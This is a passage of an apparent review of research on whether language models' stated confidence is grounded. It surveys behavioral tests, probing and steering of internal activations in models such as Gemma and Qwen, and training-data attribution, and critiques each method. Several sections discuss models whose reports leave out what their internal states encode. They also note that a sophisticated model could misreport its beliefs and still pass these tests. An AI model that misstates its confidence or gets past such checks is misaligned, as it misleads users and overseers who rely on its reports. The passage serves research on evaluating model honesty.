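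- Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should reveal nothing more about who is ill.
- As the stated probability rises, decisions should shift toward those that are worth more if the patient is ill.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses half of them as ill, of whom 45% turn out to be ill, and clears the other half, of whom 15% are ill. The model fails the first test because its decisions contain information about the patients that its stated confidence doesn't.

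Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the team predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Including the decision reduced the squared error by 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one failed.

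A model can fail the first test even if it has withheld nothing. If its number and its decision are two noisy readings of the same estimate, the two together will predict the patient's condition better than the number alone, and the test counts that as a failure. The small failures of the strongest models could easily come from rounding or from chance variation between conversations.

Yamin and colleagues say that passing comes closer to failing to falsify the model's report than to proving its belief, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Model I also passes the first test if it says 80% for every patient and diagnoses them all, because a decision that never varies carries no information about who is ill.

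### Models that mishandle the payoffs

The second prediction of the payoff rule is that models should pass more often as the penalty for a mistake grows. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the scoring rule to ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

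The mismatch was greatest on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. At penalties of 10 or more, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, yet only 26% of its decisions were consistent with the confidence it stated.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. This raised every model's score, and they conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but didn't act on it. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't support the claim that the models had useful information. All ten models still scored below zero at the high penalties, so they would have done better by passing on every question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine of the ten scored above zero, but even there, much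 of the gain could come from answering less when the penalty is high.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that separates these explanations. Eight models answered trivia questions or passed them to a stronger model for a fee. A program that made this choice using each model's calibrated stated confidence earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A program that used only each model's overall accuracy did just as well. The gain came from doing the arithmetic correctly, and a constant number like model I's would have been enough to produce it.

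Their main experiment shows how badly models can do that arithmetic. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. At the highest penalty, consulting the expert took away 1.5 points, so a model that consulted could score at most −0.5, which is less than it would get for answering wrongly on its own. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. But all seven did so more often when their confidence was low, as the first prediction requires.

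You et al. then gave the models the relevant numbers. When given the two accuracies and the costs, the models chose the higher-scoring action 59% to 69% of the time. When given the expected score of each action, they did so 83% to 99.7% of the time. The models therefore failed mostly at combining the numbers. This failure isn't universal, since 18 of the 46 models in a wider test had help rates that were not clearly above 5% at the highest cost.

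Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how an evaluator could mistake a response to wording for a response to stakes. Moon told 12 versions of four small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But when Moon kept that line and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

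Moon also supplied the probability, telling each model, for example, that a candidate answer had a 70% chance of being correct. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no actual question. Two of the four model families partly relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the supplied figure, but the other failures are hard to attribute to poor confidence estimates. These were small models, and Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at the higher thresholds they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

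A model that ignores the penalty may still state a well-grounded confidence. To check, an evaluator can state the expected scores, or apply the rule outside the model and compare the result with that of a program that uses only average accuracy.

### Acting on a number with no basis

A model can also act on a stated confidence that isn't grounded. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of the reasoning. The models could continue reasoning before they answered or called a tool for help. In every test, nine open models used tools more often after the statement of doubt than after the statement of confidence, by a median of 21 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

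The researchers had written the sentences without regard to whether the model could solve the problem. When a sentence changed a model's decision, the new decision suited the model's ability in a median of 42% of cases, only 2 points better than changing decisions at random. The models acted consistently with the confidence they were shown, even though it wasn't based on their ability.

A number that the model writes itself could have the same effect. If it writes 80% out of habit and then decides whether to answer, the decision may agree with the number only because the number is now in its context. Asking for the number and the decision in separate conversations, as Kumaran and Yamin's team did, prevents this, but it doesn't remove cues that both conversations share. For example, a model that judges only how hard a question looks will state a low number for one that looks hard and also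 decline to answer it.

Evaluators can learn more by changing the evidence and the penalty separately. In the table, four hypothetical models start with 80% stated confidence and a penalty of 1, and all answer. The contrary evidence lowers the correct probability to 40%.

| Source of the 80% | Contrary evidence, penalty still 1 | Same evidence, penalty raised to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, and the model acts on its number | States 40%, passes | States 80%, passes |
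| Habit, and the model acts on its number | States 80%, answers | States 80%, passes |
| Evidence, but the model ignores the penalty | States 40%, passes | States 80%, answers |
| Readiness to commit | States a lower number, passes | States a lower number, passes |

Raising the penalty for mistakes doesn't separate the first two models, because both apply the rule correctly to whatever number they have. It can expose the last one if its stated confidence falls, since a higher penalty shouldn't lower an estimate of correctness. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, stated confidence didn't fall. That would be evidence that the numbers didn't reflect readiness to answer if the models had also begun to pass, but they kept answering, so their readiness may not have changed either.

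## Reading and altering the model's internal states

A model's behavior often fits several explanations of its stated confidence. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also examine the computation that produces the number.

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in stages, called layers (Gemma 3 27B has 62). Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLP blocks transform the activations at each token separately. The activations at the last token determine what the model writes next. Researchers can read the activations with probes, or change them and see whether the stated confidence changes.

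### What a probe can find

A probe is usually a weighted sum. If x is the list of activations at one token in one layer, the probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of whatever the researcher wants to detect, such as a correct answer. To find w and b, the researcher collects activations from many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the formula to the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

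An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. In Gemma, for example, Kumaran and colleagues used probes to read information about the model's confidence rating from the second token after its answer, but changing the activations at that token had no effect on the rating.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

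Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare how a model's activations encode its accuracy and its stated confidence. They studied versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure accuracy, they asked each question 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. One probe predicted this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Another predicted the number the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

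The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed to state their confidence well but fail to express it.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this. These models have thousands of activations at each token, and in so many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give related results. If one probe uses only the first activation and another uses only the second, their weights are perpendicular, but their outputs will match whenever the two activations rise and fall together. In general, the covariance of the two outputs is

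wᵀΣv

where w and v are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when w and v are perpendicular.

In a further analysis that gives better evidence, Miao and Ungar found the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and the ten that best predicted stated confidence. The ten for accuracy explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence, so the information that predicted accuracy had little to do with the number the model stated. But because the accuracy probe works before the model has answered, it may mostly detect how hard the question is.

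They also tested whether the confidence direction affects the stated number. They gave the model the same question with different instructions, from "assume you are likely wrong" to no instruction, and took the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence. Adding this difference to Llama's activations raised its average stated confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The direction clearly controls the number, but because each comparison was within one question, the direction mainly captures the effect of instructions to be cautious or bold. It does little to explain why a model would normally state 90% for one question and 60% for another.

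Miao and Ungar also report an effect they call reasoning contamination. The cosine similarity between directions for confidence and accuracy reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem together. They attribute the reversal to the reasoning process. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so a written solution can't have caused the reversal, though preparing to write one might have.

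Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence toward it. On math problems, this cut the ECE from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral. The steered numbers are grounded in whatever the probe detects because the researchers built that connection, so the improvement isn't evidence of where the original numbers came from.

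### A forecaster and its probe

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The team comes from Goodfire, which builds tools for studying models' internal states, and Eternis, which makes the forecaster. The model usually gets five news articles with each question. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

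A probe trained to predict whether the answer was right was better calibrated than the stated probability, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. But it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758.

That advantage may come from the probe's training labels rather than from hidden knowledge. The probe was trained on labels that reflected how often the model was right, while the stated probabilities were never corrected against them. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Someone with the same labels could correct these numbers by Foster and Hart's method, without looking inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues tried a similar correction in a separate test on competition math, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected numbers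 were slightly better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative).

GLM-4.5-Air, which had no extra forecasting training, provides better evidence that internal states contain information missing from the stated probability. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability. After the team removed cases in which the reasoning already contained a probability, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher. A similar check on a related model, GLM-4.7-Flash, found a difference of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

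Even a clear lead doesn't prove that the model has evaluated its own answer. The Eternis forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the answer was there. Probes that used only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. But finding the answer in an article is evidence, so a confidence number based on it would still be grounded.

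### Removing articles and planting a false one

Sarfati and colleagues also removed the articles one at a time to see whether the written reasoning revealed which ones mattered. For each removal, they averaged the stated probability over three runs and compared it with the average for the full prompt. They used text similarity to check whether the reasoning had changed more than it normally does between runs.

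Of 1,303 article removals, 460 changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than usual. Someone who relied on the reasoning to learn what a forecast depended on would have missed the effect of those articles.

Some of these cases may be false alarms, because the forecasts vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the standard deviation between runs is 6.6 points, two averages of three runs would differ by more than five points about 35% of the time by chance, the same proportion as 460 out of 1,303. Text similarity is also a crude measure, since one new sentence can overturn a conclusion without changing most of the wording.

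The probe's output tracked changes in the forecast better than the reasoning did. Across the removals and a second test with planted articles, the size of the change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the forecast. For the reasoning, measured only on the removals, the correlation was 0.215. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of all cases, and in 79% of the 107 removals that had no visible effect on the reasoning.

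The comparison favors the probe because it compares two probabilities for the probe but scores the reasoning only on how much its wording changed. The paper's description of the probe as a lie detector is too strong. A model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without stating anything false, and the probe estimates whether an answer is right, not whether an explanation is honest.

In the planted-article test, the team added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. In 81% of cases, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it. In another 15%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it. In only 2.5%, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning did not mention it. The forecaster's numbers clearly depend on the evidence in the prompt, but Sarfati and colleagues found that it treated any plausible article as strong evidence. In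 this way it resembles the hypothetical model that accepts any report as true.

They also tested how much the forecast depends on the reasoning, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately. Its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after full reasoning, and its answer matched the usual one on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

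Most of the confidence was therefore fixed before the reasoning began. By contrast, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1's stated confidence was barely informative until the model had reasoned. One likely reason for the difference is that the forecaster already had much of its evidence in the articles, while R1 had to recall or work out the answer. The forecaster's number could still be grounded in the articles, even though the reasoning contributed little to it.

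### An error that a probe detects and the model doesn't report

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in multi-step arithmetic problems. They changed an earlier result, for example by multiplying it by ten or changing its unit, and had the model continue from there. Each problem appeared both with and without the error, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning which problems were hard.

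The probes detected the errors with AUROCs above 0.98 in four small models, one of which was tested both with and without reasoning. The AUROCs barely changed on new problems. The probes also scored above 0.91 on types of error absent from their training, so they had learned more than the surface features of particular mistakes.

The models' stated confidence did not reflect this information. When the models had to give a score, they almost always chose one end of the scale or the other, and high-scoring answers were wrong about as often as low-scoring ones. Only the reasoning model expressed doubt in ordinary words, and it did so in just 1% to 2% of cases.

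The probes also did no better than about chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. One possible reason is that Goel and colleagues had trained the probes to detect planted errors, and a probe trained on wrong final answers might have done better. Another is that the models got only 23% to 31% of the problems right even without a planted error, which left few right answers to spoil.

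Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode information about the errors, which may play no part in the model's answer. Their title goes further, suggesting that the models know about the errors and don't say so. In one test, the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step. The share of error cases the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

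### Following the number through Gemma

Researchers have to change an internal signal to find out whether it affects the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues did this in several ways, mostly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question. It then received a new prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer with one of ten labels, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. Gemma wrote its rating immediately after the colon.

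The experiments compare the line break after the answer with the final colon. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If those activations help determine the rating, Gemma must have evaluated the answer before processing the request to rate it. However, the prompt begins by introducing the answer as one Gemma gave earlier, which may hint at the request.

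**Steering.** The team calculated the average difference in activations between 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference didn't come from some being right and others wrong. Adding the difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, as expected if information moved from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the token before the answer, where Gemma chooses the answer's first word.

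**Patching.** The team next hid the answer from Gemma by replacing the answer's tokens with an average over many answers. High ratings fell to the lowest label. The team then restored the original activations at the line break alone, leaving the answer hidden. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activations instead recovered none. The line break therefore carries part of the information that determines the rating. The rest may reach the rating by other routes, or hiding the answer may have kept the rating low by disrupting other tokens.

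**Swapping.** To test whether the line break stores the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it, the team replaced the activations there with those from a different question. A low rating rose when the new activations came from an answer that Gemma had rated highly, and a high rating fell when they came from one it had rated poorly. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings. The line break must therefore carry information about the rating that still affects the rating when moved to another question and answer.

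**Blocking attention.** The last experiment stopped information from flowing between chosen tokens and counted how many ratings changed. The first three rows of the table come from a short prompt with a 0 to 9 scale, and the last two from the full prompt.

| Attention that the team blocked | Share of ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as in a control |
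| From the colon to the line break | Up to 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last token of the answer | 50% |
| The same, except from the line break | 20% |

These results suggest that information from the answer collects at the line break in layers 22 to 28 and moves to the colon in layers 30 to 36, before Gemma writes its rating. Gemma still gave its usual rating about 90% of the time when the colon had no direct access to the question and answer. In the full prompt, blocking only the link between the colon and the line break made no difference, probably because the information can also pass through the more than 100 tokens between them.

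Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, the information was also spread through the written reasoning, especially near its end, and disrupting only the line break had no effect.

The team also checked whether the rating just repeats the answer probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and lowest value, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The team concludes that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than the token probabilities provide.

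That figure measures how well the activations predict Gemma's rating, not whether the rating is accurate. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Whatever else the line break contributes, it didn't make the rating a better guide to correctness than that average.

### Components that push confidence up

*Wired for Overconfidence* examines the token position where the model is about to write its confidence rating. The researchers had 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they measured how strongly the model favored high ratings over low ones, then replaced the answer with the correct one and measured again. They kept the cases in which this preference fell sharply and traced the fall to particular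 components of the model.

A small part of each model accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important of the 527,743 possible connections between components were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the preference for high ratings, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of it. Most of the top components were MLP blocks in the last third of the layers, and eight of the top ten were the same for all three sets of questions. Only about three of the top ten were also among the most important components for recalling the answer.

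The researchers then repeated the search with the substitute answers from their swap test. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | −8.5 | 10 |
| The correct answer in other words | −8.2 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.7 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.7 | 7 |

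The preference fell by about the same amount each time, which suggests that these components support the model's answer whether or not it is correct. They must favor the answer the model itself produced, rather than whatever appears in its turn, because the replacements appeared there too.

The selection of cases limits this conclusion. The researchers kept only wrong answers that had received much more confidence than the truth, so almost any replacement was likely to receive less. When they ran the same search on cases where the correct answer raised the model's confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. The overconfidence circuit is therefore only part of what determines the stated confidence, and other parts sometimes raise confidence in correct answers.

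Weakening the circuit improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, steering its top ten components cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, and stronger steering cut it to 0.020. But the stronger steering also raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. If the Brier score gets worse while calibration improves, the confidence ratings have almost certainly become less informative about which answers are right. Since the original ECE came from overconfidence, Llama must have been wrong on most of these questions, so it could be well calibrated by giving low ratings across the board, the same way Model I achieves calibration.

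### How a real evaluation can miss the truth

The experiments on Gemma suggest that stated confidence comes from evaluating the answer, while the overconfidence circuit seems to operate regardless of whether the answer is right. These findings are compatible because a model can evaluate an answer using false beliefs.

Suppose a model represents Henry Feilden as an architect and has no other information about him. It then has no basis for telling that "politician" is correct and "priest" is wrong. If its stated confidence followed its beliefs, the number would fall equally for both. The substitution test found this equal drop, but it used only questions that the model had got wrong with high confidence. On such questions, confidence that follows a false belief would give the same result as confidence that doesn't depend on the truth. A better test would use questions where the model wrote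 a wrong answer but its activations favor the correct one.

This doesn't explain every case. When Seo and colleagues swapped answers in their ADVICE study, the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the test wasn't limited to confident mistakes.

A model can also evaluate its answers reasonably well and then inflate the result. Suppose its internal estimates average 60% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, and later components add 30 points to every estimate. Its stated confidence will then average 90% and 80%, which damages its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. A poor evaluation would lower the AUROC too. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 suggests a real but limited evaluation, part of which may reflect the model's readiness to commit to the answer rather than a judgment of whether it is right.

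The stored evaluation could be partly a habit, since Gemma might have learned that answers about capital cities usually deserve "Almost certain". Gemma could compute that label at the line break as easily as at the colon, and the steering, patching and swapping experiments would give the same results. These experiments show where in the model the number comes from, but not whether the signal there depends on the evidence.

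An evaluator could test this by changing both the evidence and the activations. In the celiac example, she would remove the blood tests and check that model G's number falls from 95% to 65%. She would then restore the original activations at the line break, still without the blood tests in the prompt. If the number rose back toward 95%, the evidence must have affected it through those activations. Kumaran and colleagues changed only the activations, not the evidence behind an answer, and Sarfati and colleagues changed only the evidence.

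### Difficulty, labels and access to the model

Researchers often check a probe by training another one on shuffled labels, and in the forecasting study such probes did no better than chance. This rules out some statistical accidents, but the original probe may still have learned only which questions are hard, because shuffling also removes the link between the labels and difficulty.

More useful controls give a competing predictor the question without the model's activations. When Ghosh and colleagues did this, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question often matched their probes. The competing predictor can also use a different model's activations, as in the premium-gap test. An evaluator can also sample several answers to the same question and check whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. Because the question is the same for every answer, its difficulty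 alone can't explain a correct ranking.

Probes also need many labeled examples. Sarfati and colleagues used 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes for each GLM model. Probes may work less well on new material. On questions drawn from a different news source, the Eternis probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140. That was still better than the stated probabilities' ECE on the same questions (0.178), but worse than their ECE on the original questions.

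Internal signals can fail along with stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on naming the food in photographs. Severe darkening cut the model's accuracy from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and the average probability of its answer tokens by only 6. On clear photographs, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence. But the model made only one mistake in 100 photographs, so both figures depend on where that one answer ranked.

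Apart from the GLM models, the models in these studies have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar acknowledge that their results may not hold for larger ones. These methods require access to a model's weights, which are public for all of the models studied. Kumaran and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which could run the same experiments on its closed Gemini models, but an outside evaluator would have to rely on the developer's results or on tests that need only prompts.

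## Tracing stated confidence to training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data along with its weights, an evaluator can look for the texts that shaped the model's stated confidence. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (January 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure imitation this way. Its method, TracVC, compares the influence of training texts about the question and answer ("content texts") with that of training texts that resemble the request for a confidence number ("confidence texts"). If the confidence texts have more influence, the researchers suspect that the model has learned how confident people sound without learning when confidence is justified.

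The researchers applied TracVC to 11 open models, including versions saved at different stages of training. Most came from OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training data.

### How TracVC works

The model answers a factual question, such as who escaped from Alcatraz, and then gives the probability that its answer is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. A keyword search finds the ten training texts that best match the question and answer. A second keyword search finds the ten that best match the confidence prompt and the stated probability.

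The researchers then give each text an influence score based on gradients. A gradient records how a small change in each of the model's weights would change its loss, which measures how badly it predicts a given text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the other more likely. The score is the cosine similarity

ψ(d) = (g_d · g_t) / (‖g_d‖ ‖g_t‖)

where g_d is the gradient for training text d and g_t is the gradient for the test text, which contains the question, the answer, the confidence prompt and the number. Finally, the researchers compare every content text with every confidence text and count which has the higher score. Their measure, which they call content groundness, is the ratio of wins:

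ccr = Σ 1[ψ(content) > ψ(confidence)] / Σ 1[ψ(content) < ψ(confidence)]

The sums run over all pairs for all questions, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A ratio above 1 means the content texts won more often.

Suppose there are three texts of each kind. The content texts score 0.30, 0.04 and 0.03, and the confidence texts score 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05. The top content text wins all three of its comparisons and the other two lose all of theirs, so the ratio of wins to losses is 3/6 = 0.5. With ten texts of each kind, one question gives 100 comparisons.

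### The ratios

The table gives results for 4,817 questions from five question sets, using texts from all stages of training. For the last column, the researchers removed the stated number from the test text and recalculated the scores.

| Model | Ratio | Share of comparisons that content texts won | Ratio without the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
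| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

OLMo2-13B's ratio was below 1 on all five question sets. The researchers conclude that larger models are not better grounded in content, and suggest that their greater capacity makes them more sensitive to style. But this compares a single 13-billion-parameter model with two smaller ones, and size isn't the only difference. The 13B model was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and OLMo2-7B on 4.05 trillion (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). The results show that a larger model doesn't always have a higher ratio, but they don't establish that size lowered it.

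For OLMo2-13B, the ratio was higher on questions that the model answered correctly. The researchers suggest that a model draws more on relevant texts when it has seen them in training. The smaller OLMo models didn't show this pattern. The 13B result could also come from the search, because right answers appear in the same texts as the words of their questions more often than wrong answers do. The search would then find better content texts for right answers, even if the model arrived at its stated confidence in the same way for both.

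In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, which includes the TracVC study, Xia (2026) concludes only that models "may learn" to express confidence from linguistic patterns. That caution is justified because the ratio depends heavily on how the researchers chose and scored the texts.

### Problems with the search and the scores

A keyword search misses relevant texts that use different words. TracVC's scores also favor shared words, because they use only the gradients of the input embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) developed this kind of score in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* and showed that it is a sum over the tokens two texts share. The gradient for a word such as "not" depends on the sentence around it, so the score is more than a word count. But a text that shares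 no important words with the test text will usually score low.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the most influential texts for larger models tend to share fewer words with the query. If that is truer of content texts than of confidence texts, TracVC's keyword search would miss more of the content that shaped the 13B model, which could explain its low ratio. A broader search is possible with the gradient method described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which searched more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without a keyword search beforehand.

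For the two OLMo2 models, the pretraining search also mostly covered the wrong texts. It used an index of the Dolma 1.7 collection, but Walsh and colleagues report that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens came from another collection, DCLM-Baseline. Some web pages may be in both. The mismatch doesn't affect the data from later training stages. On those data alone, the ratios were 0.80 for OLMo2-13B and 1.72 for OLMo2-7B, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on the mismatch.

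The confidence texts are also less varied than 4,817 questions would suggest. The search uses only the prompt, which never changes, and the stated number, so two questions with the same number get the same ten texts from each body of training data. If a model states only a few different numbers, its ratio depends on a small set of texts, and a few unusual texts could affect the ratio on every question set.

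The researchers acknowledge that individual influence scores are noisy, so they count wins over many pairs. But averaging the same scores can give the opposite result. For OLMo2-13B, the content texts had a higher average score than the confidence texts, although they lost most of the comparisons. The same happens in the example with three texts of each kind, where the content texts average 0.12 and the confidence texts 0.06. Whether OLMo2-13B looks like an imitator therefore depends on whether one counts wins or averages scores.

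Another method of scoring influence might also rank the texts differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), who both worked on TracVC, compared 12 such methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They found that methods based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little, and that the agreement varied by task.

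The most direct check on an influence score is to remove the high-scoring texts, retrain the model and see whether its output changes. Yeh and colleagues did this with text classifiers, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 small language models with different groups of texts removed. The TracVC researchers didn't retrain any models, so we don't know whether OLMo2-13B would state different numbers if it were trained without its confidence texts.

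### Does the ratio concern the number at all?

The ratios barely changed when the researchers left out the model's stated confidence. The researchers interpret this as robustness to variations in the model's confidence, but a measure of where a number comes from ought to depend on that number.

The change is probably small because the score covers the whole test text. The researchers could still calculate it without the confidence number, so it must also reflect how well the model predicts the question, the answer or the prompt. A number such as 0.9 is only a few tokens out of several dozen. The ratio may therefore mostly show which texts helped the model predict the other tokens, including those in a confidence prompt that the researchers wrote.

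An evaluator could isolate a training text's influence on the stated confidence by calculating the loss on the number alone, given everything before it. It would be better to compare two responses that differ only in that number. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) uses this kind of comparison for correct and incorrect sentences that are otherwise the same, scoring each training text by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For confidence, the two responses could end in "0.9" and "0.5". The subtraction would cancel most of the influence on the shared prompt, question and answer, so the highest-scoring texts would be those that made the model favor 0.9.

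Even a perfect influence score would not show whether the number is grounded, because TracVC traces what a model learned from, and grounding depends on how the model uses the case it is given. A model could learn from weather forecasts that people express confidence in percentages and still base each percentage on the patient's file. Model G could therefore have a ratio below 1. A model could also learn from texts about celiac disease to write 80% after every celiac diagnosis. Its ratio would then be high even though the number does not depend on the blood tests.

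### Teaching GPT-3 its success rates

Researchers can also choose the data that trains a model to state its confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition, subtraction and similar problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

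The model wrote a percentage in one version and one of five names in another, such as "john" or "sam", with each name standing for a level of confidence. The researchers compared the version that used names with a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
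|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, writing a percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| GPT-3, writing a name | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Simple cues | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| The same probability every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The names version clearly beat the simple cues on multiplication and division, but the cues were a weak baseline there because they did worse than a constant. On questions with several right answers, the names version almost tied with the cues, while the percentage version did much better than they did. On multiplication and division, the percentage version did no better than a constant. Lin and colleagues are right that these cues don't explain the whole result, but a better set of cues might explain more of it.

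The names used as confidence labels are evidence against one kind of imitation. People don't write "john" to mean that an answer is probably wrong, so GPT-3 can't have learned that usage from the way people talk about confidence. The names worked slightly better than ordered labels such as "low" and "high".

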